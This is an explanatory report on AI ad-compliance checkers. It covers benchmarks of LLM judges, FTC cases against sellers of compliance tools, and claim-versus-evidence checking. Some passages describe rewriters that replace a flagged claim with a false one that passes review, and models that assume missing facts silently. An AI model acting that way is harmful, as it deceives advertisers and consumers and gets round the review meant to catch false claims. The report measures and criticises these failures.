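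The reference answers are violations that the researchers planted by secretly changing some of the simulated agent's guidelines, which the agent then followed. A changed guideline might have the agent continue the conversation when it should transfer the customer to a human. Such a reply can look sensible, so a judge probably has to consult the original guideline to see what is wrong. The researchers also kept only changes that another model had failed to detect, which makes the test harder than everyday review.

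| Judge | Violations detected | Conversations judged entirely right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51–57% | 11–18% |
| GPT-5 | 78–84% | 28–47% |
| Gemini-3-pro | 91–95% | 49–57% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained for the task | 87–89% | 39–51% |

The ranges cover the three industries. The results in the last column are better than they look, because a judge that is right about 95% of individual turns would get all 17 turns of a typical conversation right only about 42% of the time, assuming independent errors. The large improvement from GPT-4o to Gemini-3-pro suggests that newer models have mostly stopped overlooking violations of a rule they are given.

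After training on 1,400 airline examples, the small Qwen model outperformed GPT-5 in all three industries, both at detecting violations and at judging whole conversations. A platform may therefore gain more from training a small checker on its own policies than from buying access to a larger model.

In 70% of the violations GPT-5 missed, it had matched the agent's turn to the wrong guideline. In another 16%, it had accepted something that resembled the required behaviour but was not equivalent. In ad review, a checker that made the second kind of mistake might treat a softened claim as a removed one.

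### Agreement with legal experts

Contact-centre guidelines are fairly concrete, but laws often use vaguer terms. When they do, the best available reference answer is lawyers' opinion. For *AIReg-Bench*, Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional high-risk AI systems, some of which were meant to break a particular article of the EU AI Act. Three people with legal training rated each excerpt from 1 to 5 for the probability that the system complied, and the median rating served as the reference answer for testing ten models.

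Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest to the experts' median, with an agreement score of 0.863, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. It was within one point of the median on all but 7 of the 120 excerpts. GPT-5 scored 0.849. The experts agreed with one another less, at 0.651 on a similar scale, partly because two of them had strong and opposite habits. Without those two, the experts' agreement rose to 0.786. A median smooths out such habits, so the models' higher scores don't mean that they judged the excerpts better than the experts did.

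Some models were too lenient. OpenAI's o3 mini gave a higher rating than the experts on 54% of the excerpts and a lower one on fewer than 2%. Telling GPT-4o to be harsh reduced its leniency but made its ratings less accurate in other respects. GPT-5 had almost no bias in either direction, so this seems to be another weakness that stronger models no longer have.

The benchmark tests how well a model applies a rule to facts that a company has written down. If an excerpt described careful testing, neither the experts nor the models could check whether it took place, because the systems did not exist. An ad reviewer who sees only the ad is in the same position, as the identical ads from Alder and Birch illustrated.

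Agreement among models can also hide a dispute among experts. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) compares 26 language models with three trained examiners as markers of Thai bar exam answers. The models and examiners generally agreed where the marking rules were explicit. When the rules didn't cover the point, the examiners split between two coherent readings, but 22 of the 26 models gave marks in or near the majority's range. A platform that polled several models about a doubtful ad might mistake their agreement for a settled answer.

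### When the policy changes

A checker that learned its policy through training faces a different problem when the policy changes. Tencent's *ARGUS*, in which models argue for and against an ad before an umpire decides, addresses this problem. Its engineers assembled 680,700 ads, including 32,700 that break one of five new policies. One policy covers tutoring ads that exploit parents' anxiety, and another covers exaggerated health claims for products that are not medicines. The reference labels follow the new policies.

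A model trained only on the old policies caught 44% of the ads that broke the new ones, and only 37% of the ads it flagged were real violations. After the full training procedure, those figures were 84% and 80%, while the share of old-policy violations caught fell only from 86% to 84%. GPT-4o, without special training, caught 59% of the new violations, but fewer than half of the ads it flagged were real violations.

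In a live test, the share of violations that went undetected fell from 1.42% to 0.92%, according to human reviewers. The system handled 76.2% of ads without human help, up from 68.5%, and false alarms fell slightly.

These gains are substantial, but they came from retraining. A checker can follow a rule because it reads the rule in the prompt or because it learned the rule in training, and Tencent's results are evidence of the second. Such a checker might have low rule sensitivity and still enforce the current policy well, at least until the policy changes again. Its engineers could measure how far it lags behind a policy change by giving it the revised policy and counting how many verdicts change before they retrain it.

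ARGUS also detected 78% of disguised ads, such as those that replace a banned word with one that sounds the same. An ordinary fine-tuned model detected 44%. The test did not include unsupported claims in plain language, which are a different problem.

### What ordinary readers would understand

American advertising law adds a difficulty, because what an ad claims depends on how reasonable consumers understand it. Insurance disputes raise a similar question when a judge has to decide what a word in a policy means to ordinary people. In one case, a contractor insured for "landscaping" had installed an in-ground trampoline on which a child was later injured. Federal judge Kevin Newsom wrote that language models might help determine the ordinary meaning of such words, since they train on so much everyday writing.

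Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, tested that idea on 138 insurance scenarios. They asked 14 open models and GPT-4 whether the policy covered each loss, wording the question in nine ways. One version ended "yes or no?" and another "no or yes?". Some of the others asked whether the model disagreed with a statement, and some reversed the order of two options. The reference answers came from an earlier survey of 1,338 American native speakers of English.

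Purushothama and colleagues found that slight changes in a question's format sometimes led models to completely different conclusions, and that the models' answers were at best moderately correlated with people's. They warn that someone with an interest in the outcome could choose the wording that gives the answer they want. An advertising platform has less reason to do this, but it could still accidentally choose a wording that gives the wrong answer.

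The study judged each model by the first word of its answer, so the models had no chance to reason first. Newer models that reason before answering may be more stable. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) also gives more reason for optimism about legal interpretation, at least for contracts. It uses questions whose known answer is the term the parties themselves would write, and finds that different legal actors and methods can recover that term from the surrounding context. Advertising has no equivalent text to recover. The closest thing to a known answer is a copy test, which measures what consumers take from an ad, and a platform could check a model's predictions against past copy tests.

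### Noticing that a fact is missing

The description of the WhatsApp case mentions an inquiry into whether the company had adequately informed its users, but not whether it had. Someone applying the rule strictly would have to answer that the facts are insufficient. But the prompt allows only "Compliant" or "Non-compliant", and the case is labelled "VIOLATES" in the dataset, so a model gets credit for guessing that a company under investigation did something wrong.

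Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Decide*, built a test in which the right answer is sometimes that the facts are insufficient. Working with Colorado's labor department, they wrote unemployment benefit cases that were clearly eligible, clearly ineligible or missing a fact that the decision required. In one example, a worker quits after a pay cut from $35 to $25 an hour, in an area where the usual rate is $32 to $38. The cut looks unreasonable, but the worker must also have objected to it, and the description doesn't mention an objection.

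Four leading AI platforms received the relevant statutes and the state's official guidance. On cases with a missing fact, they were right only 15% of the time on average, because they usually decided anyway. More elaborate prompts, including explicit instructions to withhold a decision when information was missing, led them to withhold decisions in clear cases as well.

A checklist worked better. Afane and colleagues had the system extract the facts *F* from the case and the requirements *R* from the law, and then list the gaps:

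*G* = the requirements in *R* that the facts in *F* do not adequately support

The system decides only if *G* is empty. Otherwise it answers "inconclusive" and names the missing information. This raised overall accuracy to 89%, which suggests that the weakness comes partly from how people set up the task and that engineers can correct much of it.

General progress may not stop models from answering when facts are missing. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) reviews research in which models assumed a value for a missing fact, without saying so, 41% of the time. It also cites a finding that training models to reason made them 24% worse, on average, at declining to answer. That research dates from 2025, and the newest models may do better. Grading methods can also discourage caution. In the EU AI Act test, "not necessarily" was marked wrong in 45 of 48 gradings of one question because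 the checklist required a clear "no". Virgolin and colleagues acknowledge that this may partly reflect the question writer's preference. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) points out that in most legal datasets the correct answer is always among the options, so a model never needs to decline.

Models may also detect a gap but respond to it poorly. In *LexPilot* (2026), a test of Chinese legal consultations, a specialised legal model was relatively good at detecting omissions but worse than most general models at asking a useful question about them. Models can also include the relevant facts without resolving the legal issues. In *DLawBench* (2026), another such test, GLM-5.1's memos scored 0.766 for including the facts but only 0.331 for resolving the issues.

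For an ad, the checklist would include the company's evidence. A checker that properly applied Afane and colleagues' method to the ad alone should answer "inconclusive" to almost every plausible objective claim, including "Firms skin in four weeks". That would be correct under the legal standard, but a platform could not screen ads this way without asking advertisers for their evidence. The checklist would also be harder to write than Colorado's, because the state's guidance specifies which facts each type of decision requires, whereas the FTC's six factors leave open how much evidence a particular claim needs.

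## Enforcement against companies selling automated compliance

When a company advertises that "our tool makes your ads compliant", it is making an objective claim rather than puffery, because an ad either meets a particular standard or doesn't. The company therefore needs a reasonable basis for the claim before publishing it. The FTC has acted against sellers of software for website accessibility, legal help and the detection of AI-written text.

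### A compliant website in 48 hours

The closest parallel to an automatic ad fix is accessWidget, a website plug-in that the Israeli company accessiBe promoted as a way to meet the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), the main international standard for making websites usable by people with disabilities. According to the FTC's *In the Matter of accessiBe Inc. and accessiBe Ltd., Complaint*, announced in January 2025, accessiBe promised that one line of code would satisfy 30% of the requirements immediately and that AI would handle the other 70% within 48 hours. It also promised that the software would then rescan the site every 24 hours and fix any new problems. In one video, the company offered "every business" compliance in 48 hours for $490 a year.

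AccessWidget is an *overlay*. It changes how a page looks or behaves during a visit, for example by enlarging the text or increasing the colour contrast, but it doesn't permanently change the site's code. A developer repairing the site would edit the code, perhaps by adding a description of a photograph that a screen reader can read aloud to blind visitors.

The FTC alleged that a number of websites running accessWidget still had serious barriers.

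| Part of the website | Problems the FTC alleged on some sites |
|---|---|
| Images | Descriptions were missing, meaningless or wrong, such as "Brown bread on white ceramic plate" for a picture of steak |
| Forms and search boxes | Keyboard users could not leave a search box or move to another month in a reservation form |
| Menus and buttons | A screen reader announced that the dessert tab was selected while the page showed appetizers |
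| Tables | Screen readers read out the data without the column headings |
| Audio and video | Captions or transcripts were missing or inadequate |
| PDF files | People with disabilities could not use them |
| Payment and booking pages on other domains | The subscription did not cover them, and some were inaccessible |

Compliance is hard to guarantee because every element of a site must meet every relevant criterion at the guidelines' two basic levels. Suppose a site has 200 faulty elements and the software has a 99% chance of fixing each one correctly. If the errors are independent, the chance that the whole site complies is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. A useful tool can therefore still fall far short of making "any website" compliant.

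AccessiBe's own testers found errors on nearly all the accessWidget websites they examined manually, which gave the company reason to doubt its promise. The FTC also cited accessibility experts, including the organisation that publishes the guidelines, who say that automated tests cannot establish compliance without human testing. AccessiBe disclosed that the product excluded PDFs, video and some other content, but the FTC alleged that it buried these limits in its terms of service, blog posts and minor web pages. The FTC also accused the company of disguising ads as independent reviews, including an article for which accessiBe had paid $1,900.

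Most of these problems are failures to fix something, not displaced violations. For example, a table that lacked readable headings before the installation still lacked them afterwards. A violation is displaced only if a checker rejected the old version and accepts the new one, and the FTC did not allege that any checker had approved the faulty sites.

The wrong image descriptions come closer to a displaced violation. An automated test that checks only whether a picture has a description would reject a picture of steak without one and accept the same picture labelled "brown bread". If accessWidget added that label, it replaced a missing description with a false one, much as a rewriter might replace a prohibited number with an unsupported claim. But the complaint does not establish who or what wrote the label, or that the site passed such a test.

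Web accessibility is also easier to verify than the lawfulness of an ad. A person with a keyboard and a screen reader can find many accessibility errors on the website itself, but someone examining a rewritten ad for skin cream can't tell whether the company tested the cream. A seller's promise that a rewriter makes ads lawful is therefore harder to substantiate than accessiBe's claim.

AccessiBe agreed to pay $1 million, and the FTC approved the final order in April 2025. The company may still sell the plug-in, but it may not claim without evidence that its automated products can make any website meet the guidelines or keep it compliant over time.

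*Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025) supported the deception charge but took no position on whether a business must ensure that other companies' booking or payment pages are accessible. The allegations about customers' own pages were enough to support the charge, so the FTC did not have to settle every question about accessibility law. A seller can thus deceive its customers about compliance with a law that the FTC cannot enforce.

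### Legal checks from an email address

DoNotPay, which advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", also offered a compliance checker. According to the FTC's *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc., Complaint*, the company claimed this feature could check a small business's website for hundreds of violations of federal and state law using only the customer's email address. DoNotPay warned that undetected violations could cost $125,000 in legal fees. The FTC alleged that the tool did not perform the advertised check.

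It also alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether its legal features worked like a human lawyer. Employees had not checked the quality and accuracy of most of the documents and advice, and the company had not hired lawyers to do so. None of its technology had been trained on a comprehensive, current collection of laws and court decisions.

The charges drew the same distinction as those against Aspercreme. The FTC alleged that the email-address claim was false. DoNotPay also claimed more broadly that its service operated like a lawyer, including by detecting violations on business websites and explaining how to fix them. The FTC alleged that this claim was false, misleading or unsubstantiated, so proving that DoNotPay lacked evidence for it would have been enough.

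DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000. The FTC's *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc., Decision and Order*, issued in January 2025, bars it from claiming to detect legal violations on business websites and advise on fixes like a human lawyer unless it has competent and reliable evidence. The order defines such evidence as tests, research or other evidence that is based on the expertise of professionals in the field and that qualified people have evaluated objectively. A separate provision prohibits DoNotPay from misrepresenting its ability to check "a website or any other Document" for violations of law, and "Document" would probably include the text of an ad.

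By the same standard, a company that sold an ad checker as a substitute for a lawyer would probably need to compare the checker's verdicts with those of advertising lawyers who could see the advertisers' evidence. Showing that the checker agreed with another language model would not be enough.

The order also requires DoNotPay to keep the evidence that supports its claims and any tests or complaints that cast doubt on them. Under a similar order, a company selling a rewriter would have to keep its successful tests and any review showing that many accepted ads were still unlawful.

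### An accuracy figure for the wrong text

Workado sold a detector that it claimed could classify text as human-written or AI-generated with more than 98% accuracy. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), the company lacked adequate evidence for this figure, and the underlying model was trained or fine-tuned to classify only academic writing, although Workado's customers submitted marketing content. In tests on non-academic AI-generated text, the model was right about 53% of the time, little better than chance. The FTC does not say who ran those tests, so they may not have been independent.

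Sellers of ad checkers could easily make the same mistake. For example, the compliance rate of Tencent's rewriter comes from ads that had broken four of the platform's policies. It is weak evidence of how well the rewriter would handle American health claims, and it would not support a promise to make every ad compliant, even on Tencent's own platform.

The proposed order required Workado's evidence to be sufficient in "quantity, quality, and timeliness". Timeliness would matter for a compliance checker because its accuracy can drop when a policy changes. Workado also had to describe its evidence on the relevant web page within a day of making a claim about how well a product worked. A similar requirement for compliance tools would let advertisers see whether the seller had tested a tool on ads like theirs. The FTC later gave the order final approval in a 3–0 vote.

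### What the settlements establish

All three companies settled, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. The FTC needs only "reason to believe" that a company broke the law to issue a complaint. In its order, DoNotPay neither admits nor denies the allegations, except for the facts needed to establish the FTC's jurisdiction. Fighting the government can cost millions, as it did in the Xlear case, so settling for $193,000 could make sense even for a company that expected to win.

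The findings against Kraft and POM are stronger authority than the three settlements, because both companies contested the charges and federal appeals courts reviewed the results. But the basic duty to substantiate a claim about compliance software follows from the earlier decisions on objective claims, not from the settlements, unless a court accepts Xlear's argument.

The settlements bind the companies that signed them. When the FTC announced its proposed order against accessiBe, it noted that each violation of a final consent order could bring a civil penalty of up to $51,744.

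All five commissioners, from both political parties, voted for accessiBe's proposed order and DoNotPay's final order. Three voted for accessiBe's final order after the change of administration. The commissioners disagreed far more about whether the seller of a writing tool should be held responsible for how customers use it.

### Who answers for a rewritten ad

Suppose the exam company's agency runs an ad through a rewriter, which replaces "helped 5,000 students pass" with "most of our students pass". The company approves the new line, although its own records contradict it, and a platform publishes the ad.

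The advertiser is the easiest party to hold responsible. It published a false claim about its own course, and a software suggestion is not a reasonable basis for that claim. The advertiser is also responsible under China's 2026 guidelines.

The agency may also be liable, because using a rewriter doesn't remove its own duty to check the evidence. An agency that resells the tool takes on another risk if it repeats the seller's promises. AccessiBe, for instance, offered web developers and agencies a 20% discount that they could keep as a commission, but the FTC's complaint named only the two accessiBe companies.

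The tool's seller is responsible for its claims about the tool. If it promised "legally compliant ads" without evidence, the agency and the exam company are among the customers it deceived, and the FTC could bring a case like the one against accessiBe. It is much less clear whether the seller is also liable to the students who believed the rewritten ad.

A platform that provides its own rewriter is in the same position as any other seller of such a tool, but it also publishes the result. It might invoke Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from much of the liability for what other people post, but that defence looks weaker when the platform's own model wrote the words.

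### The Rytr dispute

The FTC has taken opposite positions on whether a company is liable for possible misuse of its writing tool. Rytr sold an AI writing service with 43 uses, including writing product descriptions and Google search ads. The service also wrote customer reviews until the FTC intervened. In September 2024 the agency, then led by Lina Khan, accused Rytr of giving its users the means to deceive consumers.

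The FTC's *In the Matter of Rytr LLC, Complaint* describes a tool that needed little information to write a review. When a user entered only "this product" and "dog shampoo", it generated a review in the voice of a delighted dog owner whose pet was shedding less and had a shinier coat. The review was false unless the user had had the same experience. In one month, one subscriber generated more than 39,200 reviews of "replica" designer handbags and watches.

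The commissioners in the majority argued that Rytr had supplied the "means and instrumentalities" of deception, a theory under which a company can break Section 5 by giving someone else a tool for misleading the public. They also argued that the review tool was unfair because it was likely to flood the market with fake reviews, which consumers could not recognise and which took customers from honest businesses. In their view, the tool had almost no legitimate use.

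Truth in Advertising (2024), a consumer group, supported the settlement in a comment arguing that consumers have no economic reason to buy a tool for writing honest reviews, so its paying customers would mostly be businesses. The group also pointed out that the order did not restrict Rytr's other marketing tools, including its generators for Google and social media ads. Even the FTC's more aggressive approach did not treat ad-writing software as unlawful in itself.

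Ferguson (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, replied that people can also use pencils, printers and word processors to write false ads. He compared the review tool to the Betamax video recorder, which the Supreme Court allowed Sony to sell even though some buyers used it to infringe copyright. A consumer might use the tool for a first draft and correct the details before posting it. The complaint did not identify any published review that Rytr had generated.

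Kelley Drye also found the theory unusual. When the FTC accuses a supplier of providing the means of deception, it normally also accuses someone of deceiving consumers, but it made no such accusation against Rytr's users.

Ferguson later became chairman, and in December 2025 the commission voted 2–0 to set the order aside, with Rytr's consent. Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* notes that the agency had reopened decisions on its own initiative only a handful of times in 25 years, and nearly always to modify them. The commissioners were acting on the AI Action Plan, in which the White House told the FTC to review its past orders for undue burdens on AI innovation. They also concluded that the original complaint did not describe a violation of Section 5.

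The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* recognises at least three situations in which a supplier can be liable for providing the means of deception:

- It gives sellers deceptive marketing material, which they use on consumers.
- Its product or service is inherently deceptive.
- It knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use the product to break Section 5.

The commissioners found none of these in the complaint against Rytr. They rejected the unfairness charge too, because the complaint did not show that the tool had caused or was likely to cause substantial injury, or that any harm outweighed the benefit of easier writing.

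The set-aside order is persuasive about the gaps in the complaint, because the FTC had tested the tool and counted its output but had not traced any output to a deceived customer. It is less persuasive about what Rytr might have known. One subscriber generated 39,200 reviews of replica goods in a month, which is hard to explain by any honest purpose. A complaint that connected those records to published reviews, and to Rytr's knowledge of them, might have met the current commission's test.

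### Applying the test to a rewriter

A seller of an ad rewriter would have a strong defence in the second situation, because the tool has many lawful uses. It can correct grammar, remove an absolute claim or narrow a promise to what the company's tests support.

The first situation is harder to judge. A rewriter that suggests "most of our students pass" seems to be giving the exam company deceptive marketing material. Yet the current commissioners faulted the Rytr complaint for not alleging that Rytr "itself created" such material, even though its software had generated the reviews. They apparently regarded the user as the author. The seller of a rewriter could argue that the advertiser became the author by accepting the suggestion. But the exam company started with a claim it could prove, and the rewriter gave it a false one as the solution to a compliance problem.

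The clearest way to hold a platform liable is to show that it knew a customer was deceiving buyers. Ferguson cited an older case in which a clockmaker was liable because it had licensed its famous trademark to a company, knew that the company was using it to deceive buyers and did nothing to stop it. A platform might also be liable if it learned that a skin-cream company had no tests to show that its cream works but kept offering it new ways to say so. Knowing only that some advertisers lack evidence would probably not be enough.

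This rule could discourage sellers from auditing their tools, since an audit might reveal violations. The words "reason to know" reduce the incentive to avoid audits, because obvious warning signs can count against a seller who ignores them. Sellers also need tests to support their advertising, so skipping them carries a separate legal risk.

### Enforcement in 2026

The FTC has continued to bring cases over false claims about AI products while avoiding those based only on possible misuse. DiResta (2026) calls this a "dual approach" in *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*. None of the enforcement actions in that August survey involves software that checks or repairs ads, so the argument about rewriters remains untested.

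The closest case from 2026 concerned "Active Listening," an AI marketing service. Cox Media Group and two other companies had told businesses that it could target ads using conversations that smart devices picked up with consumers' consent. The FTC alleged that the service used no voice data and consisted of email lists bought from data brokers and resold at a large markup. In August the FTC (2026) finalized orders requiring the companies to pay a total of $930,000. DLA Piper (2026) cites the case as evidence that the agency will act when deceptive AI claims harm business customers. Most buyers of ad-compliance tools would also be businesses.

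The FTC accused Air AI, which sold to entrepreneurs and small businesses, of making unsupported claims about earnings and growth. A settlement in March 2026 banned the company and its owners from selling business opportunities and included an $18 million judgment. According to CFO Dive, the FTC suspended most of the judgment because the defendants could not pay, and the operators will pay $50,000.

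A policy statement that the FTC proposed on July 1, 2026 might affect rewriters more directly. Under the proposal, a company may deceive its users if its AI produces inaccurate outputs because the company chose to prioritise goals that conflict with what users reasonably expect. DiResta explains that the agency does not regard every inaccurate output as a violation. But a seller could be accused of deceiving advertisers about what its rewriter is designed to do if it advertises the tool as a way to make ads lawful but trains it only to win approval and preserve the sales message. A clear disclosure that the tool is designed only to win platform approval might prevent this, but a line in the terms of service would not.

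Platforms could also face new duties. In September the FTC (2026) asked for comments on whether its rule against impersonating businesses and government agencies should also address platforms' role in promoting such scams. MediaPost's *FTC Considers Requiring Online Ad Platforms Combat Fake Ads* (2026) quotes the agency's concern about platforms that "profit from optimizing online ads for third parties", whether or not those parties are legitimate. That description could fit a platform that rewrites ads, but the proposal is at an early stage. It also concerns impersonation, so it would not cover a skin-cream company that advertises an untested product under its own name.

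## Checks that test the claim against evidence

To follow the legal standard, a checker needs the company's evidence as well as the ad. Software can then do much of the work of comparing the two, though a person will often have to decide whether a test was good enough to support the claim.

### From the claim to the document

Suppose a company plans to run a video ad for a firming lotion in May 2026 and gives the checker its test reports. The checker lists every factual claim in the ad, including any made only through the pictures, and looks for a dated document that supports each one.

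| Claim | Where it appears | Document on file | Verdict | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absorbs in under a minute | Caption | Timed test on 30 volunteers, January 2026 | Supported | Keep |
| Firms skin in four weeks | Spoken line | Placebo-controlled trial, March 2026: an effect at eight weeks, none at four | Contradicted | Narrow to eight weeks |
| Dermatologist-tested | Caption | None | Not addressed | Delete |
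| Smooths wrinkles | Close-up of lined skin becoming smooth | The March trial, which measured only firmness | Not addressed | Refer to a person |

A checker working from a transcript would miss the claim about wrinkles. A model that watches the video could flag it as a possible reading, but only testing with consumers can show how many of them share that reading.

The three verdicts come from *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026), a study of language models and medical notes. In the study, a model compares each claim with a summary by the patient's doctor. The model may not use outside knowledge, so a plausible claim that is missing from the summary is "not addressed". Certainty counts as part of the claim. If the doctor only suspected an illness, a note that states it as fact is "contradicted". A note that hedges something the doctor stated outright is also "contradicted". This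 second rule makes sense for medical records but would be too strict for ads, because a company may usually claim less than it can prove.

A document can also match a claim without being good enough to support it. A survey of satisfied buyers matches the claim "firms skin", for example, but has the same placebo problem as the Aspercreme users' reports. The checker therefore needs a separate test of whether experts would accept this kind of evidence for this kind of claim. A model could probably check whether a trial had a control group and tested the same formula. Judging whether 60 volunteers were enough is harder, and a person should do it for a health claim.

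After the edits, the checker has to repeat the procedure on the finished video. "Firms skin in eight weeks" matches the trial, but viewers may still expect smooth skin if the old close-up plays behind it.

Research on checking medical claims usually compares them with published studies instead of a company's file. *Explainable Biomedical Claim Verification with Large Language Models* (2025) describes the standard method, in which software searches for studies relevant to the claim and a language model judges whether they support it. This could expose an ad that contradicts the medical literature, but it would not show that the company relied on those studies before advertising or that the results apply to its own formula.

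### Earbuds that "block it all"

*Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues, 2026) describes a check built by Anoki, a company that turns online product pages into 15-second video ads. A model compares each claim in an ad's script with the seller's listing, other stored facts about the product and any text in the listing's photos. It quotes the lines it flags, and another model call rewrites only those lines.

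One script described earbuds that "block it all with intelligent AI noise cancellation". In the listing, the seller claimed only that they block background noise on calls and filter out background noise. The model changed the line to "block background noise on calls", which removed the exaggeration and kept a specific, useful claim.

Anoki tried this on 410 ads. The judge model flagged 134 scripts and, after the rewrites, accepted 129 of them. Two people then read those 129 scripts and found 78% of them clean. After an adjudicator settled the remaining cases, 7 scripts (5.4%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 11%) still had a defect that the judge had missed.

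This figure is the closest published measure of displaced violations, and it is encouragingly low. But the defects could include awkward phrasing as well as unsupported claims, and nobody established how many of the 134 scripts were defective before the rewrite. The test also had no control scripts, which would have shown how strict the readers were.

The 276 scripts that the judge did not flag may have had problems too. In a later round of 120 ads, reviewers marked a script problem in 88 reviews, and the judge had found nothing wrong in 60 of those cases. Some of these marks may reflect taste, since the reviewers agreed with one another only weakly about scripts.

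The judge also needed complete information. When it could not read the text in product photos, it flagged figures printed on the packaging as unsupported. Human raters considered its factual judgments correct in 94% of cases with the photo text and 50% without it, although they could see both versions' answers. A compliance checker would probably also flag supported claims if a company uploaded only half of its test reports.

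A more basic limit is that a seller's listing is not proof. If the earbuds block no noise, the rewritten line is still false, but the judge would accept it because it matches the listing. The check can catch details that the model invents, such as a silicone watch case, but not those that the seller invents. For the noise claim, the FTC would want to see a test of the earbuds.

Rewording a claim to match the listing can also leave its message unchanged. In another script, "a full year of battery life" became the listing's "up to 12 months". Consumers may well understand the two phrases in much the same way, because "up to" did little to change their expectations in the Bristol Windows experiment.

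A third ad shows why the last step covers the whole video. The narrator called a suitcase "unbreakable", though the seller had described it only as tough and scratch-resistant, and an on-screen caption repeated the claim. Correcting the narration alone would have left the claim in the caption. Anoki's procedure sends an edited ad back through the full review, but Agarwaal and colleagues have not yet tested that complete cycle.

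### A log of approved claims

*Accelerate Creation of Product Claims Using Generative AI* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Claim Advisor, an internal tool at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble that searches for, writes and ranks product claims. One of its sources is a log of claims that have passed legal review, each linked to technical documents that support it. An employee who finds a suitable claim can reuse it for the same product in another sales channel, or for a similar product.

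Reuse saves work because the company has to examine the evidence for each claim only once, even if many ads repeat it. Reusing evidence for "similar" products still requires care, since a trial of one lotion may provide little evidence about another with half as much of the active ingredient.

Claim Advisor writes new claims without first checking them against evidence, so they still need technical tests and legal review before they can appear on a product. It learns from studies in which consumers picked the best and worst claims from small sets. In the main test, human experts wrote the first 30 claims, and consumers found 20% of them highly appealing. The tool then wrote two more sets of 30, each time using the earlier results, and the share that consumers found highly appealing rose to 33% and then 100%.

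Liang and colleagues do not report how many of the final 30 claims were supported by evidence. If appealing claims tend to be harder to prove, as "look 20 years younger" would be, lawyers will reject many of them and the company will lose some of the time it saved. The tool could instead start from the findings in the technical documents and look for the most appealing accurate way to express them.

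### Simulated consumers

Claim Advisor also uses a model to predict which claims consumers will prefer. A checker would instead need to predict what consumers think an ad promises. If a language model could replace people in a copy test, a platform could test every doubtful ad in minutes.

The most encouraging results concern the intention to buy. Maier, Rismal and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*, compared simulated answers with 57 surveys on personal care products, in which 9,300 Americans had rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to buy. Models that had to give a number nearly always chose the middle of the scale. The researchers got more realistic answers by letting the model describe its intention in words and converting the text into a rating. They measured success as

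*ρ* = (correlation between simulated and human averages) / (correlation between two groups of humans)

Two groups of real people would not rank the products identically either, so the human benchmark is how closely two such groups would agree. GPT-4o reached 90% of it. But the ratings don't show whether an ad misled buyers, because those who expect softer skin and those who expect to look 20 years younger could all give a cream a 4.

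Results are worse for social attitudes and values. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) tested four models on an American survey and one covering 63 countries. None predicted individuals' answers better than simple statistics based on age, education and similar facts, and on the international survey the models were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than those statistics. The models also exaggerated the differences between groups. Politics explained about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but up to about 67% in the simulated answers. Larger models did not fix either problem. The models were better at reproducing the overall distribution of answers, which is closer to what the FTC needs to know about an ad aimed at the general public.

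Tigre and Souto (2026), in *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?*, separate two causes of error. A simulated panel may contain the wrong mix of people, or give the wrong answers for the people it contains. If *w* is each group's share of the audience and *m* is the share of that group that takes a claim from the ad, then

true share − simulated share = Σ(*w*ᵣ − *w*ₛ)·*m*ᵣ + Σ*w*ₛ·(*m*ᵣ − *m*ₛ)

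where *r* stands for real consumers and *s* for simulated ones. Suppose 70% of a cream's real audience is over 50, and 20% of that group and 5% of younger people think the ad promises to remove wrinkles. The true share is 15.5%. A panel that is only half over-50s, and whose members give that answer 16% and 1% of the time, produces 8.5%. Correcting the mix raises the estimate to 11.5%, but the last four points can be corrected only with answers from real people. An advertiser might consider 8.5% safe, whereas 15.5% is well within the range that the FTC has found sufficient for deception.

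Errors of this size are realistic. Tigre and Souto cite a study in which simulated answers came within about 4 percentage points of the truth on a frequently polled question but were off by 10 to 18 points on new questions. A new ad is more like a new question. Tigre and Souto recommend trusting a simulated panel only after comparing its answers with human answers to the same question.

Arbel (2025) found in *The Silicon Reasonable Person* that some models respond to the same considerations as ordinary people when judging whether someone was negligent or had consented. But these models often weighted the considerations differently, which could change the answer in a borderline case. *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators* (2026), which uses a survey of 94 people about sunscreen, warns against using simulated respondents in place of human evidence.

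Weemaes, Sappenfield and Giri (2026), consultants who design surveys for lawsuits, suggest a more modest use in *Synthetic surveys as early-stage analytical tools for survey work in litigation*. They would use simulated respondents to try out questions and decide whether a human survey is worthwhile, but not as evidence. In ad review, a simulated panel could similarly suggest implied claims for a person to consider. None of these studies compares simulated and human answers about what an ad claims. Researchers who check a model against past copy tests should preferably use unpublished ones that can't have been in its training data.

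### The displacement rate

The *displacement rate* is the share of originally unlawful ads that are still unlawful among those that pass after rewriting:

*D* = (originally unlawful ads that pass and still break the law) / (originally unlawful ads that pass)

As before, only breaches that come from the flagged claim or the edit count.

Suppose a checker has rejected 800 unlawful ads and a rewriter edits them all.

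| Result after rewriting | Ads | Share of the 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Passes and is lawful | 513 | 64.1% |
| Passes but still breaks the law | 171 | 21.4% |
| Fails again | 116 | 14.5% |

In total, 684 ads pass, a rate of 85.5%. That is the compliance rate in *R^3*, but the other numbers are invented. The displacement rate is 171/684, or 25%. The *cure rate*, the share of unlawful ads that become lawful and pass, is

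0.855 × (1 − 0.25) ≈ 64%

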